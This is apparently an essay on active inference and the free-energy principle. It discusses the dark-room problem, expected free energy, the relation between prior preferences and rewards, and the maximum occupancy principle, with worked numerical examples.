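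This reply gives the animal a reason to leave only if its model resists learning. Suppose the animal estimates the probability of darkness by counting, and starts with one dark step out of 20. After 80 more dark steps, its estimate is 81% and its surprise has fallen to 0.21, so it could have reduced its surprise by waiting instead of leaving. Sun and Firestone therefore ask which predictions an animal might be unable to revise. People revise even a plausible candidate, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty," during a religious fast or a hunger strike. Adding an exception for each such case would turn the prediction into an after-the-fact description of what people do.

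Sun and Firestone compare explanations based on self-prediction with B. F. Skinner's behaviourism. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without reward, Skinner answered that talking to oneself is self-reinforcing. Sun and Firestone worry that self-prediction is equally empty, since a theorist can explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still. Reward explanations can be trivial in the same way, because an observer can fit a reward to any behaviour.

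In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that precision determines which expectations give way. Animals have very precise innate expectations about quantities such as blood glucose, and these optimistic expectations persist through a famine and drive foraging. In a hunger striker, ideological expectations temporarily become more precise than those about the body. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics and finds that she isn't may lower her expectation, which turns a goal into an ordinary belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues add that once a theorist has specified an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising prediction error over the long term.

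The triviality charge therefore applies only to some expectations. The expectation of a 37°C body temperature is simple to state, and it predicts shivering in the cold, sweating in the heat and a search for shade. "I do not stay in dark rooms" predicts little besides the behaviour it was introduced to explain. If precision can vary with the situation, it also has to be measured independently of what the animal does. Otherwise, the hunger striker's ideology will count as precise only because she did not eat.

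In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room" with an intravenous drip and a thermostat that keep every bodily quantity at its expected level. They doubt anyone would want to stay. A proponent of the free-energy account can add expectations about friends and hikes, but an ascetic would have different ones, and Sun and Firestone argue that these lists of expectations just restate what each person desires.

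### Expected free energy

Another reply to the dark-room problem is that an animal leaves the room to learn. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent that minimises surprise over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if exploring is surprising at first. They make this precise using expected free energy, the score by which active-inference agents rank their plans.

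*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an owl looking for a mouse. If the owl doesn't know where the mouse is, it should first fly to a vantage point. The value of doing so depends on what the owl already believes about the mouse's location.

Let π be a plan, Q(x|π) the agent's belief about the hidden state if it follows the plan, and Q(x|o) its belief after it observes o. Let C(o) be the agent's prior preferences, the probabilities it assigns in advance to the outcomes it wants. The expected free energy of the plan at a given step is

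G(π) = E[ln Q(x|π) − ln p̃(o,x)], where p̃(o,x) = C(o)Q(x|o)

The average is over the states and observations that the agent predicts. Substituting for p̃ splits G into a term for preferred outcomes and a term for information:

G(π) = E[−ln C(o)] − I(X;O)

The first term is the surprise that the agent expects relative to its preferences. The mutual information I(X;O) is the amount it expects to learn about the hidden state. A low G is good, so the agent favours plans that lead to preferred outcomes and plans that are informative. Because I(X;O) = H(O) − H(O|X), the same quantity is also

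G(π) = D( Q(o|π) ‖ C(o) ) + H(O|X)

The divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes differ from the preferred ones. The entropy H(O|X), called ambiguity, measures how unpredictable observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state.

These formulas allow a reply to another objection from Sun and Firestone. Someone who predicts that she will drink too much tonight may ask her friends to stop her. If people act to fulfil their predictions, she should instead drink more. But with separate distributions for predicted and preferred outcomes, she can predict drunkenness, prefer sobriety and choose the plan that brings her prediction closer to her preference. The drawback is that C(o) then plays much of the role that ordinary psychology assigns to desire.

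### Going straight to the food or visiting a cue

Suppose an animal has two steps in a maze with two arms. The good arm gives food on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. The animal considers each arm equally likely to be the good one. It can try an arm at once or use the first step to visit a cue that always shows which arm is good. Its prior preferences are 0.60 for food, 0.10 for finding nothing, and 0.15 for each of the cue's two signals.

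If the animal goes straight to an arm, it expects food half the time. The surprise relative to its preferences is −ln 0.60 = 0.511 for food and −ln 0.10 = 2.303 for nothing, an average of 1.407. What it finds gives it some evidence about which arm is good, so at the second step it stays if it found food and switches if it did not. It then has an 80% chance of being in the good arm and a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance of food.

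If the animal visits the cue, either signal has a surprise of −ln 0.15 = 1.897, and the animal learns everything there is to know about the arms, worth ln 2 = 0.693. At the second step, it goes to the good arm and finds food 80% of the time. The complete calculation is as follows:

| Plan and step | Surprise relative to preferences | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
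| Arm, step 1 | 1.407 | 0.193 | 0.714 | 0.500 | 1.214 |
| Arm, step 2 | 1.084 | 0.126 | 0.457 | 0.500 | 0.958 |
| Cue, step 1 | 1.897 | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Cue, step 2 | 0.869 | 0 | 0.369 | 0.500 | 0.869 |

In each row, G equals both surprise minus information gain and risk plus ambiguity, apart from rounding. Over both steps, G is 2.172 for going straight to an arm and 2.073 for visiting the cue, so the animal should visit the cue. In the usual scheme, it chooses plans with probability proportional to e^(−γG), where γ is another precision. It would choose the cue over the arm only 52% of the time with γ = 1 and 73% with γ = 10.

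The animal visits the cue first because of the information term. Without that term, the totals are 2.491 for the arm and 2.766 for the cue, so the animal would go straight to an arm. It would also eat more, averaging 1.18 meals instead of 0.80. The result depends on the preferences as well. If they are 0.70 for food and 0.10 for each of the other outcomes, G is 1.99 for the arm and 2.36 for the cue, so the animal goes straight to an arm even with the information term included.

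Ordinary reward maximisers also visit cues when the information is useful enough. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) finds that expected free energy approximates the best policy for a reward maximiser. The approximation can fail, as in the cue example, where an agent rewarded with ln C(o) would skip the cue.

The calculation also assumes that the animal can plan to go wherever the cue points. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) tested this ability separately in a maze with a cue. One agent visited the cue in every episode but did only about as well as standard planning with expected free energy, because its plans could not make later actions depend on what it would learn. The agent updated its beliefs correctly when it saw the cue, but it had evaluated its plans incorrectly beforehand.

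Information gain does not explain everything people do outside dark rooms. Sun and Firestone point out that people replay favourite songs and reread familiar poems, and that a terminally ill patient may take a long-awaited trip with little time left to use anything learned from it. They also complain that Seth and colleagues do not specify how far ahead an agent looks. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading in detail. They regard the free-energy principle as a framework and the specific models built within it as the testable part.

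### Whether expected free energy follows from the principle

The usual argument for expected free energy is a reductio. An agent's beliefs about its own future actions guide what it does. If an agent that minimises free energy did not believe it would keep doing so, it would choose plans that failed to minimise free energy, which contradicts the starting assumption. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, point out that this argument does not determine how to define the free energy of a future the agent has not yet observed.

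They argue that the natural definition keeps the form of F, with the belief that the agent will hold after its observation:

FEF(π) = E[ln Q(x|o) − ln p̃(o,x)]

They call this the free energy of the future. It differs from G only in having Q(x|o) where G has Q(x|π), and it equals G plus the information gain. Like F, it is an upper bound on surprise, here the surprise the agent expects relative to its preferences. G is a lower bound when the agent's inference is accurate, so an agent can reduce G while its expected surprise goes up. In the cue example, the plan with the lower G has the higher expected surprise, 2.766 compared with 2.491.

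Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is built into G and does not follow from minimising free energy into the future. They say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because one way of splitting it up counts information gain as a penalty. In the cue example, greater accuracy exactly cancels this penalty, and the free energy of the future equals the expected surprise. An agent that minimised it would therefore be indifferent to information for its own sake. This conclusion is weaker than theirs but still defeats the derivation, since such an agent would go straight to an arm.

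Their result also weakens the reply to the dark-room problem in *Curious Inferences*, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley wrote with Anil Seth. *Curious Inferences* argues that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics and is not an ad hoc addition. The term does follow from G, but the principle alone gives no reason to choose G over the free energy of the future.

As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose minimising the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires:

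FEEF(π) = D( Q(o,x|π) ‖ p̃(o,x) )

This quantity reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so an agent could use one objective for both perception and planning. It has the same information term as G, plus an extra term that favours states with unpredictable outcomes. With exact inference, the extra term cancels the ambiguity in the score, leaving only risk. Millidge and colleagues suggest the quantity as a fairly straightforward substitute for G in many agents, but in the cue example it reverses the choice, as the arm totals 1.171 and the cue 1.573.

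Other theorists have derived information-seeking differently. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) derives it from a free-energy functional without G's mutual-information term. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* uses ordinary variational free energy but adds prior beliefs that favour informative actions. Curiosity is therefore compatible with minimising free energy, but the theorist has to build it in through the choice of functional or the agent's priors.

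### When the information term does not help

In some worlds, the information term cannot influence an agent's choices. If an agent's uncertainty about a quantity and its measurement noise are both Gaussian, with variances P and N, the information gain is ½ ln(1 + P/N). If P/N is the same under every plan, every plan gets the same bonus. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes a finely tuned case in which different plans teach the agent different things, but P is always twice N, so each plan has an information gain of exactly ½ ln 3 (about 0.55) at every step. The term measures only how much the agent learns, so it cannot direct the agent towards the information the agent most needs.

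In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) reported a more practical failure. They built active-inference agents from neural networks and tested them on dSprites, an environment in which an agent moves simple shapes around an image. They tried five definitions of expected free energy with three ways of selecting actions, and only the agents that maximised reward solved the task. They then compared a reward-maximising agent with an otherwise identical agent that also had the information term. The reward maximiser kept using left and right, as the task required, while the other agent apparently always chose down.

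The cause seems to be the information term, which favoured actions for which two networks gave similar outputs. One network predicted the next hidden state and the other inferred it from the new image. By repeating a single action, the agent became very good at predicting that action's results but gathered too little data to learn about the others. Down was also the best action to repeat, because its average reward was zero while the others had negative expected rewards. In the theoretical definition, information gain is large when an observation greatly changes the agent's beliefs, so a term that favours small changes has the opposite effect. The experiment is therefore evidence against this implementation more than against valuing information, and Champion and colleagues conclude that the right form of the term for deep networks remains an open question.

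## Whether preferences written as beliefs are rewards under another name

An active-inference agent ranks its plans with the help of prior preferences, the probabilities C(o) that it assigns in advance to the outcomes it wants. The obvious charge is that these are rewards with a logarithm in front. Start from any reward r(o) and set

C(o) = exp(r(o))/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

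ln C(o) = r(o) − ln Z

so the log preference is the reward plus a constant. The conversion also works in the other direction. If an animal prefers berries at 0.7 and roots at 0.3, the log preferences are −0.36 and −1.20, which differ by 0.85. A reward of 0.85 for berries and 0 for roots produces the same preferences.

Theorists who work on the mathematics rarely dispute that preferences written as beliefs are rewards under another name. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) defines an outcome's utility as the logarithm of its preferred probability. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributional Active Inference* that the agent's desired distribution over states "plays the role of the reward function in RL".

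The constant is harmless as long as every plan lasts equally long. When plans differ in length, it matters, because a log probability is never positive and so each outcome counts as a penalty. Suppose an animal's preferences assign probability 0.99 to being alive and 0.01 to being dead. Each step alive then adds a penalty of 0.01, and each step dead adds 4.61. If the sum stopped one step after death, an animal with a thousand steps to live would do better to die at once, for a penalty of 4.61, than to live on, for a penalty of about 10. The sum therefore has to include the penalty for death at every later step.

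Converting preferences into rewards covers only one part of expected free energy, which also depends on the information an action is expected to provide and on a comparison of whole distributions of outcomes. Whether the agent behaves like a reward maximiser depends on how those other parts affect its choices.

### When the two give the same actions

The most exact answer comes from Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states, knows the transition probabilities and plans for a fixed number of steps without discounting. The reward R(s) depends on the state, and the preferences are

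C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s))

where β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. With two states worth 1 and 0, β = 1 gives preferences of 0.73 and 0.27, and β = 5 gives 0.993 and 0.007. As β grows without limit, the agent gives any probability at all only to the states with the highest reward.

When the agent can see the state, expected free energy reduces to its risk term, which is the expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences minus the entropy of the predicted states. The result needs a large β because of the entropy term. Suppose one action leads for certain to a place worth 1, while another leads at random to one of two places worth 0.5 each. Leaving out a shared constant, the scores at β = 1 are −1 for the certain action and −0.5 − ln 2, or −1.19, for the random one. Lower is better, so the agent chooses the random action, giving up half the reward for a more varied future.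 At β = 2, the scores are −2 and −1.69, so it chooses the certain action.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit, any sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent takes the one whose future states have the most entropy, so it keeps its options open only when this doesn't reduce expected reward.

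The best fixed sequence of actions can still be worse than the best policy. For example, suppose an animal can walk to a meadow, where grass gives a reward of 0.6, or to a tree, where fruit gives a reward of 1. The fruit is equally likely to hang on the left or the right, and the animal can see which once it arrives. A plan that fixes both steps in advance, such as "tree, then left", yields 0.5 on average, so the meadow looks better. A policy of going to the tree and reaching for whichever side has the fruit yields 1. The standard form of active inference scores each fixed sequence separately and favours the first action of those that score well, so with a large β it chooses the meadow. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this form maximises reward when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. A recursive form called sophisticated inference starts at the last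 step, finds the best action for every state the agent might be in, and works backwards. In the same limit, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps because it does the same computation as backward induction, a standard method of planning for reward.

The results also hold when the state is hidden, as long as the agent's inference is exact. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference to save computation, so the reward it obtains depends on how good the approximation is.

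The theorem shows that active inference contains reward maximisation as a limiting case, but not that every active-inference agent maximises reward. At β = 1, the animal that chose the random action was not maximising R. An observer could reproduce the animal's choice by maximising the sum of R and the entropy of the next state. The entropy term is an intrinsic reward because it depends on the transition probabilities.

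In a deterministic world the addition disappears, because each action has only one possible result. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that an agent minimising expected free energy in such a world is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive. Suppose an animal assigns a preferred probability of 0.11 to each of nine living states and 0.01 to death. The penalty is 2.21 for a step in any living state and 4.61 for a step in death, so it depends only on whether the animal is alive, and being alive is worth the difference of 2.40. Once it is safe, the animal has no reason to prefer one living state to another or to vary what it does.

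### Hidden states and the value of information

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* takes the limit of large β, where any difference in reward between plans outweighs the bonus for learning. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* compares the two kinds of agent without taking that limit. It rewrites expected free energy as an ordinary decision problem in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the reward is the expected log preference plus the expected information gain.

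When the agent plans in the rewritten problem, it predicts how its beliefs will drift over time but not how new observations will change them. An agent that planned this way for reward alone would be naive, because it would place no value on making observations. The information bonus in active inference makes up for this lack of foresight. The value of information is the difference between the naive agent's return and that of the Bayes-optimal agent, which plans for everything it might learn. The paper's main result bounds how much reward the active-inference agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal one.

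A small example shows how rough the substitution can be. Food is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the animal has one chance to choose a side. Beforehand it can rest or look, and looking reveals the side but reduces its reward by 0.6. If the meal is worth 10, the Bayes-optimal animal looks, because looking raises its expected food from 5 to 10. The naive animal expects 5 either way and rests. The active-inference animal also expects 5 either way, but it adds a bonus of ln 2, or 0.69, for looking, which is slightly more than the 0.6 it loses. If the meal is worth 1, looking raises expected food by only 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal animal rests while the active-inference animal still looks. If looking instead reduces reward by 1, the active-inference animal rests however large the meal is, because its bonus doesn't grow with the value of the meal as the value of information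 to a reward maximiser does.

Someone who thinks that animals maximise reward can treat the information bonus as a rule of thumb for finding reward that takes little computation. But an animal that persistently gave up more for information than its usefulness justified would be following the rule rather than maximising reward. The paper warns that the bonus may distract an agent from its task.

### A shared rule for turning scores into choices

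Sweeney and colleagues set out formal correspondences between active inference and six other frameworks, including reinforcement learning, optimal control and Bayesian decision theory. The closest match concerns how an agent chooses once it has a score G(a) for each action. Let π₀ be the agent's habits, a distribution over actions that it falls back on without deliberating. The agent then minimises

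G[π] = Σ π(a)G(a) + (1/γ) D(π‖π₀)

where γ is the precision of its choices. The first term is the average score and the second is a penalty for departing from habit. The best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(−γG(a))

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises reward plus the entropy of its actions. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(γQ(a)), where Q(a) is the expected return. If the habits favour no action and −G replaces Q, the two formulas are the same.

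The equivalence depends mostly on the condition about −G and Q, which assumes that the scores agree. That agreement is the point in dispute. Sweeney and colleagues say that the frameworks are "not formally identical", because they differ in their priors, losses and penalties, and because only active inference includes information gain in its objective. The equivalence therefore supports only the claim that both theories can describe an animal that usually does what it rates highest and sometimes does something else, so the fact that real animals behave this way is not evidence for either theory.

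### Berries at 0.7 and roots at 0.3

The case for a real difference is clearest when there is nothing to learn. Suppose an animal has two actions, one that always brings berries and one that always brings roots, and its preferences assign berries a probability of 0.7 and roots 0.3. There is no uncertainty, so the terms for information and ambiguity are zero, and only the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes remains.

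If the animal scores its actions one by one, each action puts all the probability on a single outcome. The penalty is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, for berries and −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, for roots. The animal therefore always picks berries, as would any animal with a higher reward for berries than for roots.

If the animal instead scores the overall distribution of outcomes that its policy produces, with p the probability of berries, it minimises

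D = p ln(p/0.7) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/0.3]

Always choosing berries still carries a penalty of 0.36. The penalty is 0.09 for an even split and zero for 70% berries and 30% roots, so the animal chooses the 70–30 mixture. No fixed reward makes this mixture the only best policy, for the same reason that none singles out an even split between two actions. An intrinsic reward can produce it if the reward for each food is the logarithm of the ratio of its preferred share to its actual share.

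Most of the equivalence results use the version that scores actions one by one. Da Costa and colleagues compute a separate divergence for each sequence of actions, or for each action in the recursive form. *Value of Information and Reward Specification* also attaches its reward to single actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' equivalence proof needs this version too, because an agent that scored its overall distribution would try to spread its time across the living states. By contrast, *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) matches the distribution of the whole system, including actions, to a target. It lists several differences between this proposal and active inference, including that active inference scores every action sequence separately. Another is that the proposal's divergence includes the entropy of the agent's inputs, which expected free energy, as the paper writes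 it, leaves out.

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) is harder to classify. It distinguishes evidence objectives, where the agent maximises the expected log probability of outcomes under the desired distribution, from divergence objectives, where the agent tries to match that distribution. In a numerical illustration with a two-humped desired distribution, the evidence objective produced a single sharp spike at the highest point, and the divergence objective reproduced both humps almost exactly. But the agent there could shape its predicted future freely. The paper's general formula compares the desired distribution with the results of one given sequence of actions, and by that formula an agent with either objective would choose berries every time.

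The divergence objective has also been offered as an explanation of probability matching. If one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although always choosing the better one would earn more. The explanation works only for particular preferences. Choosing the options in a 90 to 10 ratio produces a payoff 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agent would choose in that ratio if it preferred to receive a payoff 82% of the time. An agent that preferred a payoff 90% of the time or more would always choose the better option. Without an independent reason to expect a preference for 82%, the divergence objective can be fitted to probability matching but does not predict it.

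An animal that scores its actions one by one can also mix berries and roots 70 to 30 if it chooses with some randomness. Under the rule of Sweeney and colleagues, with even habits and γ = 1, it chooses berries and roots in proportion to exp(−0.36) and exp(−1.20), which are 0.7 and 0.3. With γ = 10, it picks berries 99.98% of the time. Akgül and colleagues arrive at a similar rule, in which the agent maximises the expected log probability of desired outcomes plus the entropy of its policy, and they compare it to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. A reward theorist can therefore explain the mixture with a reward of 0.85 for berries and a bonus for varied action.

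Giving the animal a second way to get berries distinguishes these explanations. With two actions that bring berries and one that brings roots, the rule for random choice assigns weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, so the animal eats berries 82% of the time. An animal that matches its overall distribution of outcomes to its preferences still eats them 70% of the time. After active inference is converted to reward, what remains of it is this dependence on the outcomes a policy produces, however many actions lead to them. The same pattern might also arise because the animal needs a mixed diet. A reward that rises for whichever food the body lacks could produce the same proportions, but the animal would then choose roots when it was short of them, not at random.

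### Who owns the preferences

Defenders of active inference can accept the algebra but deny that it makes preferences into rewards. They can reply that preferences belong to the agent's own model, while rewards come from the environment. This distinguishes an active-inference agent from the learner in some textbooks, but not from an animal that maximises reward, whose reward signal would also have to arise inside it. Theorists sympathetic to active inference also describe preferences in terms that fit rewards well. Sweeney and colleagues call the preference distribution "fixed, exogenous", and Millidge and colleagues add a separate desire distribution to the model because Bayesian inference alone contains no notion of goals.

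Another reply is that an agent can learn its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues mention that learning may update the target distribution. But in the reward-learning method they describe, the modeller marks certain observations as rewards and makes those the most preferred. The agent then learns how likely each state is to produce them. Suppose it begins with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for an arm of a maze, and then finds food there on 8 of 10 visits. Its estimate of the chance of finding food there becomes 9 out of 12, or 75%. It has learned where the food is, but its preference for food has not changed. A reinforcement learner that builds a model of its rewards learns much the same thing.

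Learning the preferences themselves raises a problem that reward learning avoids. If an animal updated its preferences by counting what usually happens to it, one that was often hungry would come to prefer hunger. The animal needs a standard for deciding which experiences should shape its preferences, and a defender of reward will say this standard is the reward. Natural selection could have supplied the standard, but it could equally have supplied a reward function.

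The reply with the most empirical content is that no separate reward channel exists. In Da Costa and colleagues' scheme, the agent treats reward as sensory data. Food in the mouth is an observation like any other, distinguished only by the probability that the agent's preferences assign to it. This conflicts with the claim that an agent receives reward as a special input, but not with the claim that it computes with a reward function. The active-inference agent also assigns each plan a single number, and someone who looked for that number in a brain might find it hard to tell whether it was a negative expected free energy or an expected return.

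### The inference machinery and the motive

Active inference is appealing partly because one principle seems to cover perception, action and motivation. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separate the theory into parts to see which depend on each other. In most designs, an agent updates its knowledge of what its actions do, evaluates the consequences with an objective function, and then selects an action. Active inference combines these steps and adds a variational approximation that makes the updating tractable.

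Biehl and colleagues rebuild the theory so that each part can be changed separately. An agent can use exact Bayesian inference instead of the approximation, and standard action selection methods from reinforcement learning. Their most relevant result here is that expected free energy can be replaced with other intrinsic motivations, including empowerment, knowledge seeking, and predictive information, which measures how much an agent's past reveals about its future. With a particular model of the environment and a small change to action selection, the same framework also yields a general Bayesian reinforcement learner.

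In the maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, such a replacement changes what an agent does but not how it perceives the maze. Suppose three agents have the same beliefs and the same rule for choosing, and all have seen the cue. The agent that minimizes expected free energy and prefers cheese goes to the cheese, while the one that maximizes empowerment stays where it is. The third agent, which seeks only to learn where the cheese is, has nothing left to learn and is indifferent.

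Evidence for the theory's account of inference is therefore not evidence for its account of motivation. If experiments showed that brains update beliefs by minimising variational free energy, those brains might still choose actions for reward, for control or for expected free energy. Likewise, a proof that preferences are rewards would not count against the theory's account of perception. Biehl and colleagues' reconstruction shows that objectives other than expected free energy are also compatible with the account of inference. They note that the literature suggests otherwise by presenting expected free energy as following from variational free energy, or as having the same form.

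### Whether a desire can be a belief

Philosophers have approached the same question through the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that nobody acts on belief alone. A person who goes to the kitchen for water believes that there is water there and also wants to drink, and the wanting is a separate kind of state. In *Social Motivation in Computational Neuroscience* (2017), Matteo Colombo argues that if brains are prediction machines, the Humean theory is false. His argument assumes that predictions are the only mental states that produce action in a prediction machine, and that predictions are beliefs and not desires.

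Colin Klein's *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) questions whether predictions alone can produce action. Klein argues that purely predictive models have serious trouble explaining motivation, as the dark-room problem shows. In his assessment, the proposed solutions either fit the evidence badly or demand more computation than a brain could manage. He thinks the free-energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is not literally true of real creatures. If he is right, Colombo's conditional could be sound but would not apply to people, because their brains would not be prediction machines in the required sense. His objection is strongest against theories that rely only on reducing prediction error. An agent that plans by expected free energy has a well-defined reason to leave the dark room, but such planning takes a lot of computation, as Klein's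 argument would suggest.

Whether predictions are beliefs depends on what makes a state a belief. A common test is direction of fit. A belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire that doesn't match leads the agent to try to change the world. Expected free energy contains two distributions over outcomes, and this test separates them. In the earlier example, an animal prefers food at 0.60 and faces two arms, one with food on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. If it finds nothing in the first arm it tries, its predicted probability of food there drops from 50% to 32%, but its preferred probability stays at 0.60. If both numbers were beliefs about its next visit, they would contradict each other. They are consistent only if the preferred probability is not a forecast, and it functions as a desire.

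A defender might return to the simpler version of the theory, with one distribution and firmly held expectations. That version equates desire with belief more literally, but it requires the animal to be mistaken. The shivering animal that senses 35°C but believes its temperature is 36.8°C underestimates how cold it is until it has warmed up, and it would plan badly if it relied on such beliefs.

In *Beyond Desire?* (2020), Andy Clark defends the predictive account of motivation. He argues that it can accommodate what we ordinarily explain by desire, because predictions can play different roles in guiding what an agent does. This defense is plausible, but it weakens the case against Hume, since a prediction that resists evidence and drives action has the role that Humeans give to desire. The theory would still make a new claim, that beliefs and desires are both represented as probabilities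 and interact within one system.

Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press (2020), in *Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain*, argue that a theory which explains everything by the mismatch between expectation and reality leaves key parts of cognition and behaviour unexplained. Two farmers may be equally certain that it will rain tomorrow, while one hopes for rain and the other dreads it. A theory with expectations alone cannot explain why one celebrates and the other covers the hay. Separate preferences solve the problem, since the farmers can share a forecast and differ in their preferences, C(o). The objection therefore applies only to the version with a single distribution.

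The arithmetic of probability gives a further reason to doubt that preferences are beliefs. Suppose the animal that prefers berries at 0.7 and roots at 0.3 learns to tell red, blue and black berries apart, and likes them equally. As probabilities, the three colours must share the 0.7, so each gets 0.23. If the animal scores its actions one by one, each colour now has a surprise of 1.46 nats while roots still have 1.20, so it switches to roots. But learning to tell the colours apart shouldn't reduce its appetite for berries. A designer who starts from rewards avoids the switch by giving each colour the old reward of 0.85, which raises the combined preference for berries to 0.875. The numbers then have to work as rewards, and the designer adjusts the probabilities to fit them. An animal that scores its overall distribution needs no adjustment. It eats berries 70% of the time whether or not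 it distinguishes the colours, so its preferences add up as probabilities should, and no fixed reward can single out its mixture.

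## Maximising the variety of future paths

An active-inference agent must be given a distribution of preferred outcomes. The maximum occupancy principle needs no such distribution. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose that animals act to occupy as much of the space of possible future actions and states as they can. On this account, an animal eats to keep moving, and it avoids death because a dead animal has no more paths to take. Empowerment also favours having many possible futures, but it includes options the agent may never use, whereas occupancy measures only the variety in what the agent will actually do and encounter.

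### Why the measure is entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues begin by asking how much occupancy an agent gains when it takes an action and lands in a new state. Let p be the probability of that action and that new state together, given where the agent is now. They impose four conditions on the gain C:

- it depends only on p;
- it is larger for less probable steps;
- its slope changes continuously with p;
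- the expected gain from a two-step path is the expected gain from the first step plus the expected gain from the second.

The condition on two-step paths is the most restrictive. Suppose an agent chooses among three options and then between two, with equal probabilities at each step. Each of the six paths has a probability of 1/6, so C(1/6) must equal C(1/3) + C(1/2). The function −ln p meets this condition because ln 6 = ln 3 + ln 2, whereas 1 − p gives 0.83 for the path and 1.17 for the two steps combined. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that C(p) = −k ln p, with k a positive constant, is the only function that meets all four conditions, which makes the expected gain the entropy.

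Since p is the probability of the action multiplied by the probability of its result, its logarithm splits into two parts. One measures how unpredictable the agent's choice is and the other how unpredictable the result is. With weights α and β on these parts, the value function obeys

V(s) = αH(A|s) + βE[H(S′|s,A)] + γE[V(s′)]

The four conditions alone do not yield this equation. They apply to p as a whole, which gives the two entropies the same weight, and they count every step equally, which rules out a discount factor below 1. The ratio of β to α and the value of γ are therefore additional choices. In a deterministic world β has no effect, because each action has only one result. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set β to zero in most of their simulations, including some with random events. The choice of γ can greatly change an agent's behaviour.

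### Three safe actions and one fatal one

With α = 1 and β = 0, the best policy is

π(a|s) = exp(γE[V(s′)]) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials over all the actions available in s, and V(s) = ln Z(s). The agent prefers actions that lead to places with varied futures, but it gives every available action some probability.

Suppose an agent has a single live state with four actions. Three of them keep it alive and in the same state, and the fourth kills it. Death is an absorbing state in which the only action is to stay dead, so its entropy and its value are zero. The value V of being alive satisfies

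V = ln(3e^(γV) + 1)

With γ = 0.5, the solution is V = 2.39. The agent takes each safe action 30.3% of the time and the fatal one 9.2% of the time, so it lives for about 11 steps on average. With γ = 0.9, V is 10.99, and the agent dies on about one step in 59,000.

The agent never rules out the fatal action completely, however far ahead it looks. When an action has almost no probability, making it slightly more likely adds a lot of entropy per unit of probability, while the loss of future value stays finite. The short-sighted agent would get a slightly lower value by choosing only among the safe actions (2.20) than by choosing evenly among all four (2.22).

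An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive never chooses a fatal action under either discount factor, because dying would forfeit all later reward. It is indifferent among the safe actions, so it may repeat one of them forever. The occupancy agent, by contrast, has to vary its safe actions and occasionally take a fatal one.

A long horizon makes such deaths rare enough for a defender of the principle to dismiss, but only while the animal has a long future ahead of it. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 will starve in two steps whatever it does. On the last step all four actions lead to death, so it chooses evenly among them, and the step is worth ln 4. On the step before, it takes the fatal action 8.7% of the time instead of once in 59,000 choices. The principle therefore implies that doomed animals become reckless even when recklessness cannot save them.

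### Causal entropic forces

A similar idea had appeared in physics a decade earlier. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, considered all the paths that a physical system might take from its present state over a fixed time τ. They defined the causal path entropy S as the entropy of those paths and imagined a force

F = T∇S

that pushes the system towards states with more diverse futures. The constant T sets the strength of the force.

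In their simulations, this force moved a particle to the centre of its box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in animals, a disc knocked a smaller disc into a narrow tube, which freed a third disc trapped inside. In another, two discs pulled on a string together and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that such forces might be a general thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour.

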